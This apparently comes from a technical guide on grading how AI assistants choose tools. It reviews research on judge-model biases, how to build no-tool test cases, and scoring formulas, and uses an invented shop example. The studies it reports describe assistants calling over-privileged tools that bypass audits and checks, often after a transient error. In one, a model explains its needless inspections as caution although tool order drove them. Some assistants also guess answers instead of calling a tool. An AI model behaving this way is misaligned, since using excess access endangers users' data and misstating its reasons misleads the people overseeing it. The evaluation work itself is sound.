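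Li and colleagues tested ten models on 1,543 requests about email, online shopping and files. Each model received written instructions that set the limits of its task, but it did not see the levels. The models failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of the requests, and on 75.0% to 97.8% of those where a broader tool was more convenient. These figures somewhat overstate how often the models used excessive power. They include runs in which the model chose no tool, which account for 22.8 of the 66.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues also count any tool outside the correct set as over-privileged, even if it is no more powerful than the tools in the set.

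### Capable tools with more power than the task needs

Two other studies in 2026 used tasks that every tool could complete, so a model didn't need the more powerful ones. The first, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications. One of the powerful tools bypasses them by writing directly to the database.

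The human annotators who checked the scenarios applied only the capable standard. Their guidelines required them to mark a tool as fully effective if it could complete the task alone, even if it skipped audits or safety checks. The direct write to the database passes by that standard.

Yang and colleagues needed another definition to catch such choices. Under theirs, a call is over-privileged if a tool with less power, or privilege, could also complete the task and the assistant has not yet ruled that tool out. This is a best-tool standard in which "better" means "less privileged". The verdict also depends on when the assistant makes the call, because it may already have ruled out the less privileged tools.

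Six of the eleven models made over-privileged calls in more than 30% of the scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce this problem. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

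Much of the unnecessary use of powerful tools appeared only after an ordinary tool had failed. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models. In the main test, the first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, though a second call would have worked. They also ran three of the models without the errors. One of these, Qwen3-8B, used a powerful tool in 8.1% of the scenarios without errors and 70.4% with them. A test in which every tool works the first time could therefore miss most of this unnecessary use.

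The errors also make it unclear when an assistant has ruled a tool out. Yang and colleagues stop counting a powerful call as over-privileged after the assistant has tried every ordinary tool once. Parkinson and colleagues label such a call "delayed escalation" and point out that the assistant could still have avoided it by retrying.

The distinction changed how they read their results. When they labeled each tool's description with its privilege level, Qwen3.5-397B's rate of over-privileged choices by the original measure fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But most of that drop came from the model delaying escalation, and the share of scenarios it completed without a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When they also instructed the model to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level before escalating, that share reached 51.1%.

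A rubric that allows escalation after failures should specify how many failures, and what kind, are enough to justify it. "Permission denied" may be a good reason to stop and ask the user, while "temporarily unavailable" is usually a reason to try again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It completed only 19.9% of the scenarios under the default instructions, but a grader of tool selection has no reason to fail its choice of tools.

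### Picking a standard for a purpose

A team that mainly wants to catch answers with no evidence behind them should use the capable standard. Run C fails under that standard, which also leaves fewer borderline cases to argue about.

The best-tool standard is more useful to a developer who is rewriting tool descriptions or deciding which overlapping tools to remove. The rubric should rank the criteria that make one tool better than another. For the shop, the first criterion might be a more authoritative source and the second might be fewer calls. Without this ranking, the score could change just because the judge has started to favour speed over reliability.

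For long runs, the grader should also check whether each call was justified when the assistant made it. Otherwise, an assistant could repeat a suitable query twenty times and pass every time. A team that hasn't decided between the capable-tool and best-tool standards can record scores on a scale like AgentEval's and set the pass mark later. It can't use those scores to determine whether a call was justified at the time unless the judge considered timing when scoring.

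When some tools have more access than others, the rubric should include a separate yes-or-no question about excessive power, such as "Could a tool with less access have done this, and had the assistant given it a fair try?" If this were part of the main verdict, a developer who saw a fail would not know whether the tool was useless for the task or worked but put the data at risk.

The shop's four tools only read information or run isolated code, so for most of its requests it is enough to check that the assistant chose a capable tool. If the developer adds a tool that issues refunds, the assistant could call it for a refund request before checking whether the order qualifies. The tool would be capable, and probably the best one, so only a test of when the assistant called it would catch the mistake.

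## What the judge should see and what to hide

SCRIBE instructs its judge to ignore the tool call's arguments, the output and the answer, but includes all three in the prompt. The instruction may not stop a good or bad answer from influencing the verdict. It is safer to omit anything the verdict should not depend on.

### How an answer colours the verdict

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of a classic experiment on this bias. Participants read about a physician who went ahead with a heart operation and rated that decision from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the stated risk of death was 8% in the first version and only 2% in the second.

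The closest experiment on judge models uses mathematics. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took problems with correct worked solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping a valid answer, for example by deleting an essential step. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. The models caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions that also ended in a wrong answer, but they did much worse when the answer was valid. Even the best model, Claude Fable 5, gave full marks to 16.6% of these solutions, and GPT-5 gave full marks to 48.4%.

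Part of this gap may come from disagreement about what counts as a flaw. The 195 people who graded similar but easier solutions were close to chance on those with a missing step. But Sun and colleagues also tested the answer's effect directly in four models whose internals they could edit. When they replaced a model's internal representation of the valid answer with that of an invalid one, many verdicts flipped.

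GPT-6 Astra once gave full marks to a circular solution after crediting the student with an equation they had never written. A judge of tool selection could make a similar mistake with run C by supposing that some help article might have quoted the refund total. This mistake may be less likely with run C, because a judge can't confirm a shop's refunds the way it can work out the answer to a maths problem.

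Instructions do not reliably limit what a judge considers. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. In one test, Qwen2.5-14B saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It flagged all 25 runs in which the assistant had issued a refund without checking eligibility, even though the reply reported the amount correctly and contained no error. It also flagged 32 of 50 runs with an invented product code and 6 of 50 with a wrong tool, but none of the same runs without the fault. This is a small model, and the test showed the steps influencing the verdict on the reply. When a judge evaluates tool selection, the concern is that the reply may influence the verdict on the steps, which Mohammadi did not test.

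Explicit warnings may not help either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers showed judge models the scores from an earlier evaluation, which shifted their own. The researchers tried remedies on one combination of model and task, and neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could inspect a database confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly, but still marked the run as a failure because of a false cue that it treated as expert opinion. A developer should therefore also keep earlier scores and reviewers' comments out of the prompt.

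### Halo effects between criteria

If one judge grades several criteria, its overall impression can influence every score, which is known as a halo effect. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found early signs of this. Models' scores for different qualities of a text were more strongly correlated with each other than people's scores were.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in 12 judge models that graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on five skills. It used the average correlation between the five scores after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and judge strictness, so zero would mean no halo. The judges averaged 0.26, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. On two sets of English essays, the more affected of the two trained human raters showed at least as much halo as any judge model.

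Sunkavalli then had six of the cheaper models score each skill in a separate call, and the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This supports the advice in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) to judge each criterion separately. The rest of the halo may have remained because each call still included the whole essay. A judge of tool selection doesn't need the whole run, so the developer can give it a separate call that leaves out the answer.

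### The inputs one by one

| Input | Show it to the judge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | It determines what the tool has to supply |
| Earlier conversation, with earlier calls and results | Yes, up to the call | It shows what the assistant already knew and which tools had failed |
| Available tools | Yes, as the developer described them to the assistant | Without them, the judge can't tell whether a better tool existed |
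| Chosen tool | Yes | This is the choice under judgement |
| Arguments | Usually not | A wrong date can make the right tool look wrong |
| Result of the call | No | The assistant had not seen it when it chose |
| Final answer | No | It came after the choice and may be good or bad for other reasons |

The earlier conversation matters even for simple requests. If the manager asks "And for April?", the judge needs the previous turn to know that the question is about refunds.

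Arguments are the hardest input to decide on. The judge needs to see the code in a call to `run_code`, but the developer can usually hide the dates in a call to `query_orders`, for instance by replacing each with "date". The judge then can't recognise a repeated query, but a script can compare the arguments and add a note such as "same arguments as the previous call".

*Skill evaluators*, a page in Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, describes a judge with nearly this set of inputs. A skill is a file of instructions that an assistant loads for a particular task, so choosing a skill is much like choosing a tool. The judge receives the name of the chosen skill, the catalogue of available skills, the user's request and the conversation up to the call, but nothing that happened afterwards. A separate AWS evaluator, which checks whether the assistant followed the skill's instructions, receives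 the whole session because the assistant may carry them out at any later point.

AWS also lets developers write their own evaluators. If the developer's prompt includes the full text of the skill, the platform automatically gives the judge the whole session, not just the part up to the call. This is a problem when judging selection, because a developer who only meant to describe the skill would also reveal the outcome.

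Developers can also choose what the judge considers first. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a judge of web agents that must consider side effects, loops and efficiency before deciding whether the agent succeeded. Its designers chose this order to reduce confirmation bias. SCRIBE's judge starts by summarising the answer and the arguments. It could instead judge the tool choice first, although the answer would still be in its prompt.

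A false pass in SCRIBE could also harm training. Fawzi and colleagues trained their smaller models only on examples that a judge model had marked YES on every criterion. If a plausible answer led the judge to give a mismatched tool a YES, the smaller models would have learned from that choice.

Hiding the rest of the run can make a preparatory step harder to judge, because its purpose may only become clear later. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, had six models score whether an action had helped achieve a goal in a simulated household. One of them was JEV, a model built to choose between options. In runs that ended in success, JEV's average score for the actions was 0.41 when it was given the record only up to the action, and 0.59 when it was given the whole run. The other five models' scores also rose.

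In one run, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. With the record cut off at each action, JEV scored putting the cold mug away at 0.79 and opening the microwave at only 0.20. Given the whole run, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76. Showing only the immediate result made the score for putting the cold mug away even less accurate, raising it to 0.90.

The whole run is therefore useful for identifying which steps contributed to success, for example when training a model. It is less useful for judging tool selection, because a poor choice can help by luck and a sensible one can fail to help. If the judge doesn't see the rest of the run, a developer could include a worked example of a preparatory call in the prompt so that the judge doesn't mark such calls as inappropriate. A general reminder is less promising, since a hint to consider dependencies changed the same six models' success rates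 by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points when they were choosing actions themselves.

### Missing or partial lists of tools

According to AWS, Strands Agents and Google's Agent Development Kit record which skills were available, but Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK does not. Without that list, AWS's selection evaluator judges the chosen skill against only the request and the conversation.

Without a list of the available tools, a judge can apply the capable standard but not the best-tool standard. It also can't tell whether the assistant invented the tool. So a team that compares pass rates from two frameworks could be comparing a strict test with a lenient one. The developer can usually rebuild the list from the assistant's configuration. If not, the team should separately report the verdicts made without the list.

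A partial list causes a different problem. When an assistant has hundreds of tools, a search program may give it only a handful for each request. Suppose the manager asks how long customers have to return an item, and the program supplies `search_help_pages` but leaves out `get_refund_policy`, so the assistant searches the help pages. A judge who sees the full list and applies the best-tool standard would fail this choice, even though the assistant could not have made a better one.

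The judge should therefore see the list of tools the assistant had when it made the call, so the developer has to log that list. A separate check can compare it with the full list to find out whether the search program left out a tool the task needed. If the assistant searched for tools itself, the judge should assess that search as another call.

### Arguments inside a selection score

Galileo, which makes software for evaluating AI applications, defines "tool selection quality" as Splunk does, so a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments fails. A developer who relies on the metric's name to interpret that failure might rewrite tool descriptions that were clear enough.

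Galileo asks the judge model several times and takes the majority verdict. This evens out random variation but not a bias that every attempt shares. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from taking the majority of three verdicts. The majority missed 42 invented promises, and all three attempts had missed 32 of those.

Arize has separate evaluators for the choice of tool and the way the assistant called it, but the arguments can still affect the verdict on the choice. In Arize's tutorial about a travel assistant, the selection judge failed a `search_flights` call with the right cities because its dates were in 2023, "making the selection contextually incorrect". A flight search was the right tool, and the other evaluator should have judged the dates. The selection judge could see them because its input includes the assistant's complete call.

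This example doesn't show how often the problem occurs. In the tutorial's first experiment, all 30 requests passed on tool selection, even though the assistant used 2023 dates there too.

### Judging against a request, a subtask or a plan

The judge also needs to know what the tool was supposed to achieve. An early benchmark, *ToolEyes* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), took this from the assistant's own stated plan. It tested ten models with a library of 568 tools and had each model write a short thought before every call. GPT-4 then rated how well the chosen tool fitted that thought compared with the other tools. GPT-4 saw the tools' documentation, the thought and the chosen tool, but not the user's request.

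The score for tool selection combined this rating with a check against the documentation:

score = (r₁m₁ + r₂m₂ + … ) / N

Here, *m* is the match between the tool and the thought, from 0 to 1. *r* is 1 if the tool exists and the parameters fit its documentation, and 0 otherwise. *N* is the number of turns in which the model followed the required format. An assistant that made one call with a match of 0.9 and another with a required parameter missing would score (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45, however suitable the second tool was.

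By this measure, run C could score close to 1 if the assistant just wrote "I will search the help pages for the refund total" before searching them. Ye and colleagues graded the model's understanding of the request separately, so the bad plan could still lose marks there, but not under tool selection. They also had the judge give 5 out of 10 whenever the thought was empty, whichever tool the model chose.

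AgentEval's judge has a similar limitation, because it compares the tool with a subtask from the assistant's plan. The user's request is a safer reference, since the assistant did not write it. In long tasks, however, a request such as "Prepare the monthly report" may be too general to show which tool the assistant needs at the seventh step. The judge can then compare the tool with the subtask, and a separate check can establish whether the subtask serves the request.

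The assistant's written reasoning can help the judge recognise an unusual but workable choice, such as checking the order records to find out whether the website was down. It can also lead the judge to accept a poor choice. A reasonable compromise is to judge every call without the reasoning, then judge the rejected calls again with it and record both verdicts.

### The answer-swap test

Developers who use a ready-made evaluator may not be able to change what the judge sees. They can still measure how much the assistant's answer affects the judge's verdicts by keeping the request and the tool call fixed and swapping a good answer for a bad one.

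Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to find out what influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels giving a text's date or author changed judges' verdicts, but the judges almost never mentioned them. Checking a judge's agreement with human graders can also miss the problem if the graders have read the answers. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who read a model's reasoning about moral questions reported more errors when its final verdict was wrong, even if the reasoning contained none. The two researchers who labelled SCRIBE's 60 instances could also see the assistant's responses.

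The tester collects a mixture of suitable and unsuitable tool calls and writes two final answers for each, one correct and clear, the other plainly wrong. Everything before the answer stays the same. Runs A and B from the shop already form such a pair. The judge assesses each version in a fresh conversation, so it never sees both.

Suppose a team does this for 200 calls and gets these invented results:

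| | Passes with the bad answer | Fails with the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with the good answer** | 128 | 24 |
| **Fails with the good answer** | 6 | 42 |

The verdict changed in 30 of the 200 pairs, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from 10.7% to 20.6%.

Some of these changes may be random, since a judge model can give different verdicts on identical input. The team should judge the good version twice and count how many verdicts change. If 8 of 200 change, random variation changes about 4% of verdicts. The team should run all the judgments in one session. When Mohammadi reran a judge two months later on a newer version of the software that served the model, the judge repeated its earlier decision on only 289 of 400 runs.

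Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so the difference between the two directions is a better measure of bias. Here, the pass rate is 76% with good answers and 67% with bad ones, a difference of 9 percentage points. The standard error is √(24 + 6 − 18²/200) / 200, or about 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 14 points. Under an exact McNemar test, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 by chance is about 0.001, so the judge in this example is clearly giving credit for the answer.

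The team should then look at the 24 calls that passed only with the good answer. If 18 of them used a mismatched tool, as in run C, the good answer produced 18 false passes, and the other six were suitable calls that failed only because of the bad answer.

Even if no verdict changes in 100 pairs, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. A judge that gives every call the same verdict would also show no changes. The 8-billion-parameter judge in Mohammadi's study flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 without a fault, so swapping the answers could hardly have changed its verdicts.

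The team should therefore also keep the answer fixed and swap the call, for instance replacing `query_orders` with `search_help_pages`. This time the verdict should change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran a similar test, keeping the conversation and rubric fixed and changing a response to reverse the correct verdict. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, although ambiguous rubrics or badly constructed responses may explain some of the misses.

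## When no tool was needed or none could do the job

In run D, the shop's assistant guessed the refund total without calling a tool. A judge that grades each call separately misses this kind of error, and it also gives no credit when an assistant is right not to call a tool. Calling no tool is also a choice, so the rubric needs a standard for it.

### Four situations and the right response to each

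Necessity is whether the task needed any tool at that point. The right response also depends on whether an available tool can do the job and whether the user has given enough information to act on.

| Situation | Example from the shop | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The request needs a tool, and an available one can do the job | "What was last month's refund total?" | Call the tool |
| The request needs a tool, but none of those available can do the job | "How many people visited our website last month?" | Say so, without guessing |
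| The assistant already has the answer, from the conversation or from general knowledge | "What was that total again?" | Answer directly |
| The request is too incomplete to act on | "How much did we refund in those two weeks?", as a first message | Ask which two weeks |

Some requests seem to fit two rows, so graders need an order of priority. The annotation rules in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provide one. The assistant should answer if it has enough information to do so, and call a tool if it has enough information to act. It should say that it cannot help only if no realistic clarification from the user would solve the problem. Annotators also have to read the earlier turns and tool results, because a request that was incomplete at first may be complete later in the conversation.

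These cases complicate the advice to hide the assistant's answer from the judge, because when the assistant calls no tool, its reply is the only sign of what it chose to do instead. A separate judge can read the reply and pass only a label to the selection judge. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) has a suitable prompt, which tells the judge to sort a response into one of four behaviours (direct answer, tool call, request for information, or inability to answer) and to ignore its accuracy. The selection judge can then compare the label with the situation without learning whether the answer was good.

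### Should the assistant call a tool now, and is this the right one?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance*, split the judgement into two steps. They built a system that learns from an assistant's past tool calls and writes advice on how to use each tool. A judge model first grades every past call on ten yes-or-no items, and the first two concern selection:

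1. "Should the tool be invoked now?"
2. "If should, is the chosen tool appropriate?"

For the first item, the judge considers whether the assistant has all the information the call needs, whether the environment is ready, and whether the assistant should have used another tool first. The remaining items cover the inputs and the response.

Separating timing from tool choice helps a developer see what to fix. If the assistant calls `query_orders` before it knows which two weeks the manager means, the error is in timing, and a better description of the tool's purpose won't help. If it searches the help pages for the refund total, it has called the wrong tool at the right time.

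The prompt has gaps, though. Every item starts at 0 and the judge awards a 1 if the call satisfies it, so a call that fails the first item will probably get a 0 on the second too. The developer then can't tell a suitable tool called too early from an unsuitable one. It would be better to mark the second item "not applicable" in that case. The notes on the first item also focus more on whether the call is ready to run than on whether it is needed. A web search for the capital of France is ready to run, so a judge could pass it even though most models can answer without it. The prompt includes the schema of the called tool but has no separate place for the other tools. The judge also receives only the calls that the assistant made, so it would never see run D.

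Wang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the quality of the judge matters. Their advice raised the accuracy of a small assistant, Qwen3-8B, on a tool-calling benchmark from 58.3% to 67.0% when the large Qwen3-max was the judge, but only to 62.2% when Qwen3-8B was the judge. That comparison covers all ten items together, so it doesn't show how often the judge was right about the first two.

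A version that also covers missed calls would grade each of the assistant's turns, with or without a call:

> 1. Given the conversation so far and the available tools, should the assistant have called a tool? The answer is no if it could already answer the user, if no available tool could supply what was missing, or if it first had to ask the user for something.
> 2. If yes, did it call a tool that could supply what was missing? If no, did it respond correctly without one, by answering, asking, or saying that it could not help?

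Run D is a missed call because the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. Arize's Phoenix evaluator also fails an assistant that misjudged whether it needed a tool, but it groups this error with the other reasons for failing.

### The judge prompt in *From Text to Voice*

Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, converted written tests of tool calling into spoken ones. Companies often have no list of correct calls for their own customer conversations, so the researchers also wrote a judge prompt that works without one. The judge receives the conversation, the available tools and the assistant's response, and replies with 1 or 0. An assistant earns a 1 if it identified the right tool for the customer's concern, or if it "accurately identified that none of the tools are relevant" and therefore called nothing.

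Under this wording, an assistant gets credit for admitting that it can't count website visitors. The wording doesn't cover cases where a tool is relevant but unnecessary, or where the assistant asks for details first. In two of the researchers' examples, judges decided such cases for themselves.

In one case, a user asked about the capital of Jamaica. The assistant answered "Kingston" from memory, but the expected response was a search of a document collection. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both failed the answer when they were shown the expected call and passed it when they weren't. In the other case, a user wanted a hotel in Portland, and the assistant asked about dates and preferences. The expected response was an immediate search using only the city. When the judges weren't shown the expected call, Gemini-2.5-Pro passed the assistant and GPT-5 failed it. The human annotators preferred Gemini's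 verdict.

A developer can settle both cases with a rule. If the company wants every factual answer to come from its documents, the assistant should have searched for Jamaica's capital. If the hotel tool requires only a city, asking for more details was optional, and the rubric can accept either response.

The study doesn't show how well the part about calling nothing works. Laskar and colleagues ran the judges on a set of conversations called Confetti, keeping only the 313 cases that required a tool call. Any credit a judge gave for calling nothing therefore contradicted the expected answer. All three models scored higher when the judges couldn't see the expected calls. Some of that rise came from reasonable alternatives like the Kingston answer, but some could be undue leniency towards missed calls.

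### How test sets build no-tool cases

The simplest method is to pair a request with tools that have nothing to do with it. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with one such category, called irrelevance, which tests whether models can abstain from calling a tool. According to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit, this category has 240 cases in the original set and 884 in the "live" set, which comes from users. Together they make up 22% of the benchmark's 5,106 samples.

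According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), a model passes such a case if it explains that no function applies or simply replies without a call. An honest refusal and an invented answer therefore both pass. For example, if a tester removed `query_orders` and the shop's assistant guessed "About $3,900", as it did in run D, it would pass.

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built a test to close this gap. They note that the tools in BFCL's irrelevance cases are often so unrelated to the request that the mismatch is obvious. Their own cases are closer, such as a request for students' grades when the only tool looks up student records. They began with BFCL questions written by people and used a language model to remove any that a sufficiently knowledgeable model could answer without a tool. Most of the remaining questions became three test cases:

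- The original question, for which the right response is the original tool call.
- A related question that the tool cannot answer, for which the right response is to say so.
- The original question without one required piece of information, for which the right response is to ask for it.

The full test has 3,652 cases. In 258 of them the model has no tools, so any tool it calls is made up. Ross and colleagues checked 50 of the unanswerable questions by hand and found problems with nine, including three that a model could partly answer without a tool.

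When2Call excludes every question that a model could answer from its own knowledge, so a direct answer is always wrong. A high score therefore doesn't show whether an assistant avoids calling tools for things it already knows. To test that, a tester needs cases like those in When2Tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents this benchmark, which contains tasks of graded difficulty. An easy task might be to multiply 235 by 48, and a hard one to multiply numbers in the trillions. The hardest factual questions are about invented people and events, which no model could have learned about in training.

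Developers can also remove the right tool from a task that the assistant normally completes. Wang and colleagues' tests include 500 tasks whose correct tool is missing from the list. This is the easiest way to test a working assistant, but someone has to check that none of the remaining tools could do the job in an unusual way.

### Recent models on these tests

Choosing among tools and deciding whether any of them applies appear to be separate skills. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports BFCL results for a system that uses JEV, a model built to choose between options. The system picked the right function in 98.4% of 1,800 decisions, but its accuracy was 52% on 100 separate cases about whether a function applied at all. Its average confidence in its incorrect calls was 0.778, so a developer who blocked every call with confidence below 0.7 would still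 let many of them through.

Laskar and colleagues ran spoken versions of 300 When2Call cases. They scored only whether the model called a tool, so here too a model that made up an answer could be marked correct for not calling one.

| Model | Called a tool when it should | Held back when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 92.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 85.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 74.1% | 58.8% |

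Models can also be too reluctant to call tools. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared six models in an assistant that explains predictions about health. Kimi called no tools in the cases that needed none, but it came last on every other measure. One of the two Gemma models had the best balance, with the highest combined accuracy, at 89.8%. Its rate of unnecessary calls was 2.3%, compared with 7.0% for the other Gemma model and 9.3% for Gemini.

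### An assistant that always calls a tool

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's developer tests two assistants on 200 requests. Half need a tool, and the right response to the other half is to call none.

| | Assistant X: called a tool | Assistant X: called nothing | Assistant Y: called a tool | Assistant Y: called nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 requests that needed a tool** | 100 | 0 | 93 | 7 |
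| **100 requests that called for none** | 100 | 0 | 12 | 88 |

If the developer had tested only the requests that needed a tool, X would have scored 100% and Y 93%. Across all 200 requests, X scores 50% and Y scores 90.5%. An assistant that never called a tool would also score 50%, so the developer should look at the two rows separately.

The overall score also depends on the mix of requests. If 90% of the shop's real requests need a tool, X would be right 90% of the time and Y 92.5%. The scores differ by only 2.5 percentage points, even though X mishandles every request for which it should not use a tool.

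An older model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaved much like X in the tests by Ross and colleagues. It called a tool in 1,287 of the 1,292 cases that required one. It also called a tool in 2,039 of the 2,357 cases where it should have asked a question or admitted that it couldn't help, and it chose the right alternative in only 94 of them.

Training a model to refrain from calling tools can also reduce its correct tool calls. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of all these situations, which raised its correct admissions of inability from 218 to 850 out of 1,295 but lowered its correct tool calls from 1,261 to 992 out of 1,295. A developer who tested only the no-tool cases would have missed the decline.

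Prompts can have the same side effect. When Sun, Liu and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, Qwen3-4B made fewer calls on both easy and hard tasks. For each reduction of one call per task, its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. The larger Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy, so the effect of such a prompt on accuracy has to be measured for each model.

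### Finding out whether the model needed the tool

A grader can see from the conversation whether the assistant already had a figure, but it is harder to tell what the model knew from training, which varies between models. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore define a tool as necessary when the particular model can't answer the question without it. By that definition, the four models they tested made the wrong decision about calling a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. The definition also means that a label such as "needs a tool" can go out of date when the developer switches to a stronger model.

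Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also titled *To Call or Not to Call*, turn this into a measurement. They run each task once without the tool and once with a compulsory call, and score both answers from 0 to 1. The model needed the tool if its score without it falls below an acceptable level. The benefit of the call is

benefit = score with the tool − score without the tool

An assistant may need help that none of its tools can give, in which case calling one has zero or negative benefit. If the assistant already gets the maximum score of 1 without a tool, a call cannot improve the answer and may make it worse.

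GPT-5.5 described people, places and other entities with a web search tool available. It scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose, which led it to search on 32% of tasks. Choosing the better option for each task in hindsight would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39%. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but frequently on the wrong tasks. The real gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is probably smaller, because the model's answers vary at random and choosing in hindsight always takes the higher score, even when it was higher only by chance.

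A single correct answer without the tool doesn't show that the model could rely on its memory. A developer should repeat the task several times. Even ten correct answers out of ten are consistent with an error rate of up to 26% (the one-sided 95% limit), which may be acceptable for trivia but not for a customer's refund.

### Needless calls that seem harmless

Suppose the manager asks for 15% of $80 and the assistant uses `run_code` to get $12. The tool was suitable and the answer is right, but a capable model didn't need it. If the judge records this as a bad choice of tool, the developer may waste time on the tool's description. With a separate "needless" label, the developer can see that the problem was calling a tool at all. If the developer has told the assistant to use a calculator for all sums, however, the call was required.

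Whether a needless call should fail the run depends on its possible consequences. A team can count needless calls to read-only tools without failing the run, but a needless call that sends an email or changes a record should fail it, even if nobody complained.

Extra information can make an answer worse. In one of the web search tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B scored high on factual accuracy for 150 of 500 tasks without searching. When it had to search, its score dropped on 48 of those 150. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found a similar effect on simple maths problems, where access to a tool lowered Gemini 3's accuracy by 11.5%. When a needless call leads to a worse answer, the judge should still label the call needless and count the damage in the verdict on output use.

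### Calls that check a known fact

An assistant may also call a tool to confirm something it probably knows. The grader can ask whether the result could have changed what the assistant did next. If the manager returns a day later and asks for June's refund total so far, a new query is worth making because there may be new refunds. Checking the refund policy again before paying out a large sum may also be worthwhile, even if the assistant remembers it, because a mistake would be expensive.

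An assistant may run a check that cannot tell it anything new. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door to open. The instructions told the model which key worked and that an optional inspection would only repeat this information. The model inspected the key first in 14 of 48 sessions, and in three of those it had already named the right key. It opened the door in all 48 sessions, so a score for task completion would not show the unnecessary inspections.

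The checks also didn't follow from any doubt about the task. When a short exchange about penguins came before the same instructions, the model made no inspections in 48 sessions. In a related test with two working keys, it inspected a key first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was listed first. When Yin later asked the model to explain four of these decisions, it cited caution for the checks and never mentioned the order of the tools. A judge should therefore not excuse a check just because the assistant says it was being careful. This was a small study of one model, and it didn't measure how often a useful check prevents a mistake.

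## Turning verdicts into a score

To compare two versions of an assistant, a developer has to combine the verdicts on many calls and runs into a score. The formula can matter as much as the verdicts. A run in which the assistant starts with the wrong tool and then calls all the right ones can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on the formula.

### Scoring against expected tools

If the testers have listed the expected tools, a short script can compare that list with the tools the assistant called. Suppose the manager asks whether all of May's refunds followed the shop's policy. The testers expect `query_orders` (A) and `get_refund_policy` (B). Three standard measures apply:

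precision = expected tools called / all tools called

recall = expected tools called / all expected tools

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, a benchmark for testing judge models on tool-calling plans, use a stricter formula for tool selection:

set-mismatch score = max(0, 1 − (extra + missing) / expected)

Here "extra" is the number of tools the assistant called that were not on the list, and "missing" is the number on the list that it did not call. Another measure, coverage, is the same as recall. All these measures count each tool name once, however often the assistant calls the tool.

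In the table, C is `search_help_pages` and D is `run_code`.

| Tools called | Precision | Recall (coverage) | F1 | Set mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

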